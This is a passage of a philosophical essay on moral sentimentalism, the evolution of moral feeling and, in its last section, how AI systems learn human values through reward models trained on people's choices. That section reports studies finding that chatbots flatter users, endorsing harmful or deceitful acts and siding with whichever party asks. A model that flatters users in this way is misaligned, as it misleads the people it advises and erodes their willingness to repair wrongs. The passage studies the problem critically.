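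This deals with a misinformed moral sense, but Burnet's worry also covers one that has all the right information and still approves of the wrong things. Hutcheson replied that we cannot call the moral sense itself good or evil, just as we cannot call the sense of taste sweet or the sense of sight white.

Smith disagreed. He imagined a man who cheers at the barbarous execution of someone who has done nothing to deserve it. We wouldn't hesitate to call this man depraved, although he has made no mistake about the facts and the fault lies entirely in his moral feelings. Smith was surely right that we judge people's moral feelings as well as their actions. But we judge them by our own moral feelings, so this isn't the independent test Burnet wanted.

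Hutcheson also challenged Burnet's side to state their own test. They might say that we should pursue the public good because it is best for everyone to be happy. If "best" means morally best, the argument is circular. If it means that there will be more happiness, they have to say whose. If each person approves only because he will be happier himself, the test is self-interest. If he approves because everyone will be happier, he still has to explain why he approves of other people's happiness, and Hutcheson thought he could do so only by appealing to a feeling.

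Burnet thought that an analysis of this kind could end in reason instead. He argued that tracing a moral claim back to a natural affection leaves us with something nobody has proved, while tracing it back to reason leads to a self-evident principle.

But a self-evident principle is one we accept without proof. Burnet would say that it needs none, because anyone who understands it can see that it is true. However, "it is best for everyone to be happy" might seem obvious to us only because we are fairly kind. Hume's malicious creature could understand the principle and find it repulsive. Burnet could answer that the creature sees the truth and hates it, but we would have no obvious way to tell this from a case in which there was no truth to see.

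### Blackburn on the imagined case

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn offers sentimentalists a better reply to Balguy. He argues that they can reject the claim that if we had different feelings, it would be right to kick dogs, even though their theory seems to imply it. On his view, this is a moral claim, and a bad one, because it makes whether we may kick dogs depend on our feelings. Most of us think it depends on the dog's pain, which would be just as great if we enjoyed watching.

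When we imagine a world whose people admire cruelty, we therefore judge it by the feelings we have now. We still judge that kicking dogs would be wrong there and that the people who admired it would be horrible. We do the same in more familiar cases. Suppose someone offers a woman a pill that would make her enjoy her sister's unhappiness. She would refuse it in disgust, even if she knew she would be delighted with it afterwards.

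Not every sentimentalist can give this reply. Someone who thinks "wrong" just means "disapproved of by the people present" has to accept that cruelty would be fine in the imagined world. Blackburn can avoid this because, as an expressivist, he denies that calling an act wrong describes what anybody feels. A sentimentalist who defines wrongness by an ideal observer could get the same result by giving the observer the feelings people actually have.

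The malicious creature could likewise reply that kindness would still have been bad even if the creature had been kind. Each of us would condemn the other, and Blackburn offers no neutral position from which to decide between us. He would deny that anyone could occupy one, because a judge with no values would have no reason to prefer either side.

I think this is enough to answer Balguy's original question. Sentimentalists do not have to say that cruelty would be good if we admired it. Balguy and Price could still want an account of the creature's mistake. Price can say that the creature fails to see a truth, while Blackburn can say only that it is cruel. Price's answer sounds more satisfying, though it would be no more likely to change the creature's mind.

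### Why obey the feeling?

The remaining question is about authority, and Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, gives the best-known statement of it in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that a theory can adequately explain why people have moral motives and still not help someone decide whether to act on them. She imagines a theory on which right actions are those that help preserve the species, and evolution has given us a strong instinct to do them. Someone who might die doing her duty could believe this theory and still wonder whether to do it. If a drug could remove the instinct, the theory would give her no reason not to take it.

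Catharine Trotter Cockburn, an English philosopher who defended Clarke, had made a related complaint in 1743. As Boeker records, she argued that the uneasiness we feel after doing wrong results from our obligation and cannot be its foundation, because we condemn ourselves only if we think we have broken an obligation. This is true of a driver who feels guilty because she thinks she should have left a note on the car she scraped, but less clearly true of a small child who feels uneasy because his parents have always scolded him for taking things. Even if the child's uneasiness comes before any thought of obligation, he can ask when he is older why he should take any notice of it.

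Hume's first answer is that requests for reasons have to end. If you ask a man why he exercises, he may say he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he may say illness is painful. He cannot give a further reason for hating pain, and Hume thought it absurd to ask for one. Something has to be desirable for its own sake, and Hume believed that virtue is. This answer may satisfy people who already love virtue, but J.'s neighbour can trace his own reasons back to the pleasures of scuba diving without finding any obligation to J.

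According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume held that moral requirements bind us because of the kind of creatures we are, with our particular pleasures and pains, our families and friendships, and our feelings of approval. Korsgaard finds an argument for this near the end of the *Treatise*, where Hume wrote that the moral sense grows stronger when it reflects on itself and approves of its own sources. When we ask where our approval of kindness comes from, we find sympathy, and we approve of that too because it leads people to help each other. On Korsgaard's reading, moral feelings have authority for us because they survive this reflection. She calls the method reflective endorsement.

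This is a real test, because some ways of thinking fail it. Hume argued that if we judged the reliability of our understanding strictly by its own rules, we would lose confidence in everything. Feelings can fail the test too. Suppose a woman disapproves of left-handed people and then remembers that she got this from a superstitious schoolteacher. She will probably be embarrassed and may stop disapproving. But she is unlikely to be embarrassed to learn that she disapproves of cruelty because she cares about its victims.

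The test gives sentimentalists a way to distinguish feelings that deserve some trust from those that are merely strong. But Hume's malicious creature would pass it. The creature likes whatever causes misery, and its inverted moral sense causes plenty of misery, so on reflection it would approve of that moral sense. Hume, as Korsgaard reads him, could reply that we are not malicious creatures, and that human beings are the ones asking why we should be moral. This reply is fair, but some human beings do not much mind doing wrong.

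### The sensible knave

Hume's sensible knave is honest except when he thinks he can cheat safely. If he feels no reluctance to cheat, reflective endorsement cannot help with him, because he has no moral feelings to reflect on.

A more interesting knave feels some reluctance to cheat and approves of that reluctance. He is glad that people have a sense of justice, since nobody could trade or keep property without one, and he brings up his children to have it. Then a client overpays him by 10,000 euros and will never notice. He feels a twinge of conscience, still thinks it good to have a conscience, and keeps the money. He has endorsed the disposition in general without endorsing the action it prompts in this case.

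Hume's own theory of justice helps this knave, since it allows that a single just act may do harm. Korsgaard uses this point against Hume. In her example, a lawyer discovers that her dead client made a second, valid will, which leaves his fortune to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. She could destroy it without anyone finding out. She disapproves of destroying wills, but if Hume is right, she disapproves because respecting wills is generally useful, and she knows that respecting this one is not. Understanding her disapproval therefore gives her less reason to act on it in this case.

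Hume could answer that people can't switch a disposition off whenever it becomes inconvenient. Someone who cheats whenever it is safe does not have the sense of justice he claims to be glad of. Hume wrote that an honest person's dislike of treachery is too strong for any profit to outweigh. This is plausible psychology, and it explains why honest people return the money, but it does not give the knave a reason to become more like them.

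Hume also tried to give a selfish person a reason to be kind. He asked readers to imagine that they could choose their own strongest desire. Satisfying any desire is pleasant, he argued, but kindness is also pleasant to feel and to remember, and it wins other people's goodwill, while the rich and ambitious attract envy. A person who cared only about his own happiness would therefore choose to be kind. Hume added that giving money away is no more of a loss than spending it any other way, since a miser also uses up his income to satisfy a passion.

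These are good reasons to bring up a child to be kind, but they give little reason for honesty to the knave, who can be generous to his friends, enjoy their affection, and still cheat a client he hardly knows. Hume more or less conceded this when he wrote that justice is the one virtue by which a man "may often seem to be a loser". He then called successful cheats the greatest dupes, because they give up a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This would presumably not persuade a knave who values what he gains by cheating.

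### The same questions for God and reason

Balguy and Clarke thought reason could answer the questions that feeling could not, and Pufendorf relied on God. But the same questions apply to their own theories.

A believer who traces our moral feelings to a good God has to say why God is good, and he usually appeals to God's nature and stops there. A rationalist has to say how reason finds moral truths. If he says only that reason has a power to perceive them, he too gives the kind of explanation Molière mocked, that opium causes sleep because it has a power to cause sleep. Clarke compared this power of reason to our ability to do mathematics. But Hume pointed out that in geometry we use known relations in a figure to discover others, whereas we have to know all the circumstances of an act before we approve or condemn it.

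Hume also argued that it is circular to say that right acts are those that agree with a rule of right. Rationalists held that reason finds this rule by examining the moral relations of actions, but the rule was supposed to explain those relations. Hutcheson objected in his *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* that agreement with truth cannot separate good acts from bad ones either, because there are as many truths about robbery as about respect for property. For example, the claim that robbery discourages industry is as true as the claim that respecting property encourages it.

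The Euthyphro dilemma is the form in which believers know the question of what would be right if things were different. Rationalists can answer it most easily, by saying that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt or commanded, just as seven and five would make twelve even if everybody miscounted. Cockburn added that God was free not to create human beings, but that once he had given them their nature, it made some ways of treating them unfit, and even he could not change this. A sentimentalist can agree that cruelty would hurt such beings whatever onlookers felt about it. The two sides still disagree about whether the unfitness of cruelty is anything more than the hurt it causes and our horror at it.

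Authority is no easier for the rival theories to explain. J.'s neighbour could accept that God commands gratitude, or that ingratitude is unfit in Clarke's sense, and still ask why he should care. Clarke answered that anyone who sees what is fit is already obliged to do it, but the neighbour would deny this. Korsgaard argues that people who reflect on their desires cannot act without treating some considerations as reasons, and that this ultimately commits them to valuing humanity in themselves and others. The philosopher David Enoch replies that someone could ask why he should be an agent in her sense, rather than something very similar without that commitment. Korsgaard's defenders answer that anyone who asks for a reason is already an agent. That is a good answer, but it shows only that the neighbour must have some reasons, and it is much harder to show that what he owes J. must be one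 of them.

Showing that rival theories also face the relocation objection does not by itself answer it. It does help sentimentalists with the question about origins, because every explanation leaves some cause unexplained, and it is unfair to fault a theory for failing to do what no theory could. The question about cruelty is fair, and rationalists have the simpler answer to it, although Blackburn's answer is good enough to keep sentimentalists from having to approve of cruelty.

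On the question of authority, the comparison shows only that other theories face the same difficulty. Nobody has given the neighbour an answer he would have to accept. This is a bigger problem for philosophers who promised him one, such as Pufendorf, Clarke and Korsgaard, than for those who set out only to explain why people take J.'s side.

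## Where shared moral feelings come from

Hume left another science to explain why people care about each other. Biologists took up the question, beginning with Charles Darwin, who wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied the moral sense purely from the standpoint of natural history.

### Darwin's clever social animal

Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed nearly as far as ours. Such an animal already enjoys company, feels some sympathy for its companions and does them small services, as monkeys do when they pick thorns out of each other's fur. It only needs a better memory. Hunger and anger are strong while they last, but they soon pass and are hard to recall vividly, whereas attachment to the group is always there. A man who has stolen food from a companion still feels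 that attachment after his hunger has gone. When he compares it with his faint memory of the hunger, he wishes he had acted differently.

Darwin illustrated this with swallows, which sometimes fly south in autumn and leave a late brood to die in the nest. A mother swallow's urge to migrate is gone by the end of her journey. If she had a human memory, she would then be unable to stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger.

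Once animals of this kind could talk, they could tell each other how to behave. Darwin thought sympathy would make them listen. He also traced the love of praise and the horror of scorn to sympathy, much as Hume had. Habit would then strengthen both their sympathy and their tendency to listen.

Darwin's argument from memory explains regret better than it explains guilt. A man might resent his brother for forty years and soften for an hour at their mother's funeral. His resentment is the more lasting feeling, and he may well regret softening, but he need not think that he did wrong. Butler had said that conscience outranks stronger motives because it has authority over them. Darwin replaced strength with persistence, but a feeling's persistence does not give it authority either. He thought the word "ought" merely implied awareness of some rule of conduct, however it arose, as when we say that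 a pointer ought to point.

One of Darwin's cases shows how little remorse depends on what the broken rule requires. A magistrate in Western Australia told of an Aboriginal man on his farm who had lost a wife to disease and believed he owed it to her to kill a woman from a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life if he did. The man stayed for some months, grew thin and could not rest or eat, then vanished for over a year and came back in good health. Another of his wives said that he had killed the woman. Darwin had this story at second hand, but he was willing to call the man's misery remorse, which would mean that conscience can torment someone for failing to kill a stranger.

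Darwin did not expect every intelligent social animal to have our morality. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The writer Frances Power Cobbe thought that virtue would not survive if people generally accepted such a theory. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that human societies had often controlled their populations by killing infant girls.

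Sidgwick assumes that intelligence would improve the bees' morality whatever their instincts were. More intelligent bees might see that they could keep the hive going without killing, but they would prefer the milder method only if they already minded the killing.

### Kindness within the family

Darwin also saw that natural selection seemed to work against good people. In *The Descent of Man*, he wrote that a tribe's bravest men would die in larger numbers than the rest, and that a man who gave his life rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children. He answered that a tribe with many loyal and courageous members would defeat other tribes, and that praise would lead even men without a deep instinct for self-sacrifice to imitate heroes. He added that the habit of kindness might be inherited, an idea that biologists have since largely abandoned.

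The victory of one tribe over another does not fully solve the problem, because cowards in the winning tribe would share in the victory and still have more children than the heroes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton offered a solution for relatives. Natural selection favours helping a relative, as the introduction to *Evolution of Cooperation* explains, when

r > c / b, or rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that they share a given gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. Suppose a gene inclines people to give up 2 offspring when doing so gives the recipient 6. A full sister has a one in two chance of carrying the same gene, so when the recipient is a full sister, the gene gains 6 × ½ = 3 on average and loses 2, and it spreads. The gain is only 1.5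 for a half-sister and 0.75 for a first cousin, which is less than the loss. For this help to spread the gene, r must be more than one third. Sterile worker ants have no offspring, but the queen they help passes on copies of their genes.

Hamilton's rule explains how Hutcheson's benevolence could have evolved, at least between parents and children, without implying that family love is secretly selfish. A mother who runs into a burning house wants her child to live. She need not want copies of her genes to survive, and for most of human history nobody knew that genes existed.

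Darwin thought affection began in the family and then extended to unrelated members of the group, and he used this to criticise Smith. As he understood Smith, the sight of pain moves us only by reviving memories of our own pain. Darwin objected that a stranger's suffering should then move us as much as a friend's. He suggested that a friend's suffering moves us more because social animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community. People have to correct this bias when they take up Hume's common point of view.

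### Helping people who cannot repay you

Unrelated people can still gain by returning favours. According to Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the probability that the same two people meet again must exceed c/b, the cost of a favour to the giver divided by its benefit to the receiver. If the benefit is 6 and the cost is 2, that probability must exceed one third. The prospect of meeting again may explain why J. expected something from a man who lived nearby, but it does not explain why readers who will never meet either of them should care.

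In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed that a person who helps gains a good reputation, which leads other people to help him. This works only if the probability q that people know the reputation of the person they might help exceeds c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains.

A village with two kinds of people shows where the rule comes from. Whenever two villagers meet, each has one chance to help the other, at a cost of 2 and a benefit of 6. Discriminating villagers help everybody except those they know to be selfish, while selfish villagers help nobody. When two discriminating villagers meet, each gets 6 and gives 2, and so gains 4. A selfish man among discriminating villagers gives nothing and gets 6 whenever the other person does not know about him, so he gains 6(1 − q) on average. If villagers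 know one reputation in four, he gains 4.5 and selfishness pays. If they know half, he gains only 3. The two do equally well when q is one third. In general, discriminating villagers hold their own when

b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c / b.

This shows how helpful people can keep their advantage once they are common, but it doesn't explain how they become common. If villagers know half of all reputations, one discriminating woman among selfish neighbours helps half of them and gets nothing back. With these numbers, people like her do better than the selfish only when they make up more than half the village. This kind of cooperation might have started in small groups of relatives, who had another reason to help each other.

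Reputation also has to depend on whom people refuse to help. If every refusal harmed a person's reputation, people would damage their own by turning away a known cheat. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) used a computer model in which groups with different norms competed, and one simple norm came to dominate. Under it, people gain a good reputation by helping those who have a good one or refusing those who have a bad one, and gain a bad reputation by doing the opposite.

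This norm handles J.'s neighbour well, since others could refuse to mend his gutters without losing their good name. But it would give J. a bad name for mending them, whereas most people would only think him too soft. The norm also ignores motives, so a woman who helps because her brother threatens her would get the same good name as one who helps gladly. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* (2005), Nowak and Sigmund wrote that this kind of cooperation leads to moral judgement. The models show why a tendency to keep track of who deserves help would be useful, but "good" in them is only a label that determines who gets help next. They don't show why people who apply the label should feel admiration or resentment.

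### Choosing partners and controlling bullies

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, distinguish how moral judgement works from why humans came to have it, and explain the second by partner choice. Suppose two people can fish together, but one insists on keeping most of the catch. The other can leave and find somebody who shares equally. Someone who always gives away most of the catch will find partners easily but have little fish left. Over time, people who divide things roughly according to what each contributed will do best.

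Baumard and his colleagues also suggest that the most efficient way to keep a reputation for fairness may be to be fair. Someone who cheats only when it seems safe has to judge the risk correctly every time, and may lose all his partners after a single mistake. The desire to deserve praise that Smith described may therefore have arisen because people who really wanted to be fair made fewer mistakes than people who wanted to look fair, rather than growing out of the desire for praise by habit.

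Partner choice explains fairness better than it explains generosity. In *From partner choice to equity*, a commentary on the theory, Warneken argues that human fairness characteristically involves helping those in need regardless of merit. People feed a neighbour who is too ill to fish, even though he has contributed nothing and may never be worth choosing as a partner.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gave more weight to punishment. In his theory, as *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas 2020) describes it, the majority in early human bands formed coalitions and enforced rules that they thought would serve the group. People who could not restrain themselves fared badly, so those with something like a conscience left more descendants. Boehm called this social selection. Unlike ordinary natural selection, it works partly through people's intentions. The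 rule-makers know what conduct they want, even if they don't know that they are changing human nature.

In the models of cultural evolution developed by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, customs spread because people learn selectively from others, for example by copying the successful, and because groups with useful customs outlast groups without them. Cofnas objects that the moral customs of early bands spread mainly because powerful coalitions imposed them. Both explanations could be true at different stages, since a coalition may impose a rule on adults whose children later learn it by imitation.

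Children can also learn from approval and disapproval. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* compares a child who learns not to eat a poisonous mushroom by eating one with a child who learns because an adult scolds her when she reaches for it. Children who mind being scolded are more likely to survive, if the adults know about mushrooms and wish them well. The paper adds that people who often move camp can't own much, so a good reputation may be their most valuable possession.

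Of these mechanisms, kin selection best explains benevolence. Indirect reciprocity, partner choice and punishment explain why people care so much about esteem, and partner choice may also explain why they want to deserve it. Culture helps determine what they esteem and how far beyond the family their benevolence reaches. Benevolence towards people who can never return anything is the hardest part to explain. It may have started as feeling for family and spread because groups were small and most people in them were relatives or regular partners.

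### From an instinct to a rule

Even if these histories are correct, a feeling that guides one's own behaviour is not a judgement about how everyone should behave. Cofnas's example is the incest taboo. The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people evolved to feel no desire for those they grew up with, who are nearly always their siblings, and that the taboo grew out of this aversion. But the taboo covers siblings, including those raised apart, rather than everyone a person grew up with. It also applies to other people's behaviour, while the aversion affects only one's own. Cofnas concludes that Westermarck's theory fails and that many other evolutionary explanations of moral rules have the same two gaps.

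Hume and Smith help explain how moral feelings extend from one's own conduct to other people's. If a woman would resent a man who took her food, and can imagine being someone else whose food he took, she will tend to resent him on that person's behalf. Evolution need only have given her resentment and the ability to imagine herself in another person's place, not a rule against theft. This explanation works less well for incest between consenting adults, since neither of them resents it. An onlooker might feel revolted when she imagines doing it, but, as with the guest who spits into his own glass, she need not think it wrong.

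### Sixty societies

If humans inherited their moral feelings from common ancestors, people everywhere should approve of many of the same things. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping one's family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 moral judgements of such behaviour, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the islands of Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

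In *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the study to another 196 societies. They used a computer program to count words associated with each kind of behaviour in accounts of these societies, and again found most of the seven kinds in most societies, with small differences between regions.

The original result is impressive, but the researchers looked only for forms of cooperation, so they could not discover how much of a society's morality concerns other matters, such as food, sex or the treatment of the dead. Word counts are also a crude measure, since a text can mention bravery often without showing that anybody approves of it. The categories are broad too. "Helping your group" does not specify who belongs to the group, which is often what people disagree about. Darwin noted that tribes condemned murder and robbery among themselves but honoured their members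 for killing outsiders.

Shared moral verdicts can have sources other than shared instincts. Locke traced them to everyone's interest in other people's honesty. A rationalist could say that everyone has worked out the same truths. The evidence from the 60 societies is consistent both with the view that moral feelings evolved to support cooperation and with the view that every society faces similar problems and finds similar solutions.

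### Gods who punish

Some psychologists think that shared feelings were not enough to hold large societies together. Ara Norenzayan and others have argued that people could cooperate with large numbers of strangers partly because they believed in gods who watched them and punished wrongdoing.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the idea in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019), using records from 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They reported that belief in moralising gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex, so it could not have caused their growth. But many early societies left no evidence of their beliefs about gods, and the team treated missing evidence as a sign that people did not believe in moralising ones. Since written evidence becomes common only in complex societies, this would make the belief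 seem to arrive late even if it had been there all along. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the result depended on this treatment of missing data, and the team retracted the paper in 2021.

Whitehouse, Peter Turchin and others then collected more evidence and repeated the analysis with new measures of belief. They again found that belief in supernatural punishment did not drive the growth of societies, and suggested that warfare and the resources to support it had encouraged both the belief and the growth. The new study deserves more trust than the retracted one, but historians still must infer what people believed from temples, graves and the writings of a few priests and kings, so the order of events remains uncertain. Whichever came first, fear of a god's anger could have made people keep promises to strangers only if they already understood promises, and Norenzayan does not claim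 that belief in gods created moral feelings.

### Street's dilemma

If natural selection shaped moral feelings, some philosophers think that this should make us doubt certain theories of morality. An argument that the causal origin of a belief removes our reason to hold it is called a debunking argument. The best known is in Street (2006), *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Its target is realism, the view that some truths about what is good or right do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Price and Clarke were realists in this sense. In outline, Sharon Street argues:

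1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has some relation to them.
3. If there is no relation, most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths.
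5. Science offers a better explanation of what our ancestors valued.
6. So realists cannot give a satisfactory account of the relation.

Street supports the first premise by comparing what people believe with what they might have believed. Nearly everyone thinks we owe more to our children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do something in return. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. A creature with values like that would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

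Street thinks people inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, like a bird's urge to feed its young, rather than finished moral judgements. If those tendencies had been different, our considered judgements would probably have been different too. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. If we had evolved like lions, we might not blame anyone for such a killing. Street admits that details of this history are speculative, and Cofnas goes further, saying that all such explanations show only how our moral beliefs could have arisen. But the dilemma depends only on the general claim that selection had a large influence.

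To explain the third premise, Street argues that if natural selection has no relation to moral truth, letting it shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could reply that people correct their values by reasoning. Street answers that we can only test some values against others, and if natural selection distorted them all, we would be relying on distorted values to correct the rest.

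The other option is to say that our ancestors survived because they could see what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who cared for their children had more children who survived, which is enough to explain why people care for their children. Adding that they ought to care doesn't improve the explanation. Seeing a fire helps an animal because the fire could burn it, but moral truths can't physically harm anyone. People also tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Natural selection easily explains this tendency, but a realist who thinks it mistaken can't say that our ancestors acquired it by seeing the truth.

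### Who escapes, and at what price

Street's argument does not threaten sentimentalists who think that moral truth depends on our attitudes. If they are right, it is no surprise that people often judge correctly, and they could give Ritchie the same answer. Street holds a view of this kind. On the version she uses as an example, a judgement is true for a person if that person would still hold it after testing all their values against each other. People can still be mistaken on this view. For example, a man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up this belief after comparing it with everything else he values.

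The difficulty applies to Roeser's view, since the moral facts she believes in do not depend on feeling. Ritchie accepts the difficulty and uses it to argue that God exists.

Sentimentalists who trace our moral standards to our feelings have to accept that those standards depend on an evolutionary history that could have gone differently. Blackburn replies that we judge Darwin's bees by the feelings we have now, so we need not approve of sisters who kill their brothers. But Street points out that the bees could likewise judge us by their feelings. If "wrong" gets its meaning from the speaker's actual feelings, the bees and we mean different things by it, so neither side is mistaken and we don't actually disagree. Blackburn can say that we do disagree, since we express opposing attitudes, but he offers no neutral way to decide between them. Anyone who accepts Darwin's history and also wants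 the bees to be objectively mistaken will see this as a serious drawback.

Realists dispute the argument. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues by considering both the possibility that a claim about value, such as that pleasure is usually good, is true and the possibility that it is false. If it is true, natural selection has led us towards the truth, because animals that enjoyed eating and disliked injury did better, and we inherited a tendency to think pleasure good. Our ancestors did not have to recognise that pleasure is good for this to happen. If the claim is false, our values are badly mistaken, but then scepticism is correct and is no objection to realism. Skarsaune concludes that evolution raises no new problem for realists in either case.

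Street could answer that realists are not entitled to assume the first possibility when the reliability of their values is in question. That is fair, but she has to rely on our ability to judge explanations, which also evolved. Skarsaune's argument shows that realism is consistent with our knowing what is good. It leaves a coincidence unexplained, because natural selection would have led us to think pleasure good whether it was or not. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, tries to remove the coincidence by defending the view that our ancestors did track moral facts. Cofnas describes another way this might have happened. Early rule-makers might have discovered moral truths by reasoning, enforced them for thousands of generations, and so bred people whose consciences agreed with those truths. But Cofnas doubts that this happened, and the rules Boehm describes would have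 served the majority's interests whether or not they were true.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolutionary explanations undermine most moral beliefs, but they defend one, that everyone's happiness matters equally. They argue that natural selection would not have favoured concern for complete strangers, so people must have reached this belief by reason. Yet the belief could also have come from evolved sympathy, extended to strangers by habit, argument or growing contact between societies. Reasoning may have helped to extend that sympathy without revealing a moral truth independent of what people care about.

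### What an origin can settle

Evolutionary accounts like Darwin's answer the question Hume left open, at least in outline, and weaken one argument for a divine source of moral feelings. On these accounts, creatures who admired kindness looked after their young and worked well together, so even an indifferent cause could have produced them. A believer can still say that God created these creatures through evolution, but can no longer say that kindness would be inexplicable without him.

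Knowing how a feeling evolved might also change how much we trust it. If coldness towards outsiders helped our ancestors to compete with other tribes, people who feel it today may reasonably wonder whether it responds to anything about the outsiders themselves. But parental love evolved too, and few parents would trust it less after reading Hamilton's explanation of it. Both feelings would have helped our ancestors to leave descendants, so people who reject the coldness and keep the love are relying on what they already value.

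The neighbour is in the same position. He might learn that his ancestors survived because they returned favours, and that he inherited his faint discomfort about J. from them. He could also learn that some of them did well by accepting help and giving nothing back whenever they could get away with it. Both inclinations are natural, and nothing in their history obliges him to prefer returning favours, though that inclination would have got J. his lunch.

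## What this means for machines that learn human values

People can be kind to one another, but they also cheat one another, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from them could pick up either behaviour. In value learning, an AI system infers or acquires human values from people's behaviour, judgements or feedback. Such a system could acquire at least three different things.

A machine could learn the verdicts people actually reach, such as that the neighbour in J.'s story is to blame, which is what most readers think. It could instead learn the verdicts people would reach after correcting for bias and ignorance, such as the one the neighbour's sister would reach if she set aside her affection for him. Or it could acquire the dispositions that produce verdicts, such as sympathy and the love of esteem, and respond to J.'s story roughly as a person does.

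### Learning from what people choose

Today's chatbots learn mostly from verdicts. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes how developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers, and finally on people's choices between pairs of answers. In one common method, developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score each answer. The reward model then serves as the chatbot's reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Training tends to increase that number.

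Suppose J.'s neighbour asks a chatbot whether he treated J. badly. Answer A tells him that he did nothing wrong, because J. never named a price. Answer B tells him that he owed J. at least a lunch. If the reward model gives these answers the scores a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 people in 100 will choose A. After each choice, training adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable. A choice of A widens the gap a little, and a choice of B narrows it by about twice as much, because the model gave B a lower probability. If 69 people in 100 do choose A, the scores settle about 0.8 apart.

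Adding 100 to both answers' scores would leave the reward model's prediction unchanged, so a high score shows only that people tend to prefer an answer to others, not that it is good. People's choices also don't show their reasons. One person might choose A after thinking hard about what favours require, and another because he once did the same thing to a friend. Smith distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it, and a reward model is trained only on data about praise.

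This matters because people like flattery. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. If people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would endorse about 60. Some of the questions described harmful acts, including deceitful and illegal ones. The models endorsed these 47% of the time, according to Stanford University (2026), where two of the researchers work.

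The technology news site The Decoder describes one case from the study. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was all right. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

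Users prefer flattering models. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the quarrel. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model that predicted these people's preferences perfectly would score the flattering answers higher.

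The human advisers might also have been wrong, so a difference from them does not prove error. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study with a finding that avoids this difficulty. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. J. and his neighbour could ask the same chatbot about the roof and both be told they were right. Hume expected people to contradict each other in this way if they judged only from their own positions.

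It is less clear that training on people's choices is the main cause of flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how it could be. If flattering answers are more common among a model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall, training it towards high scores will produce more flattery. Suppose 10 of 100 typical answers from a model flatter the user, including 4 of the 10 that score highest. Training the model to answer only as it does in those ten would raise the rate of flattery from 10% to 40%.

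*Don't Blame The Preferences* presents evidence that training on people's choices between answers plays only a secondary role in making models validate users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of these choices and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and people often favoured validation most strongly where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

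A model does not always learn flattery from people's choices, and it may pick up some of it earlier in training. Learning it earlier would not make the model's moral judgements more trustworthy, because the ordinary writing it learns from also reflects what people approve of, whether or not they should.

### Whose corrections count

Developers could instead train a system on corrected verdicts. Some corrections are easy to agree on. People who compare answers should know the facts, for example, and the neighbour should not be the only judge of answers about himself. But a robber who knows all the facts about a robbery may still admire it, so developers also have to decide whose standards to use when correcting other people's verdicts.

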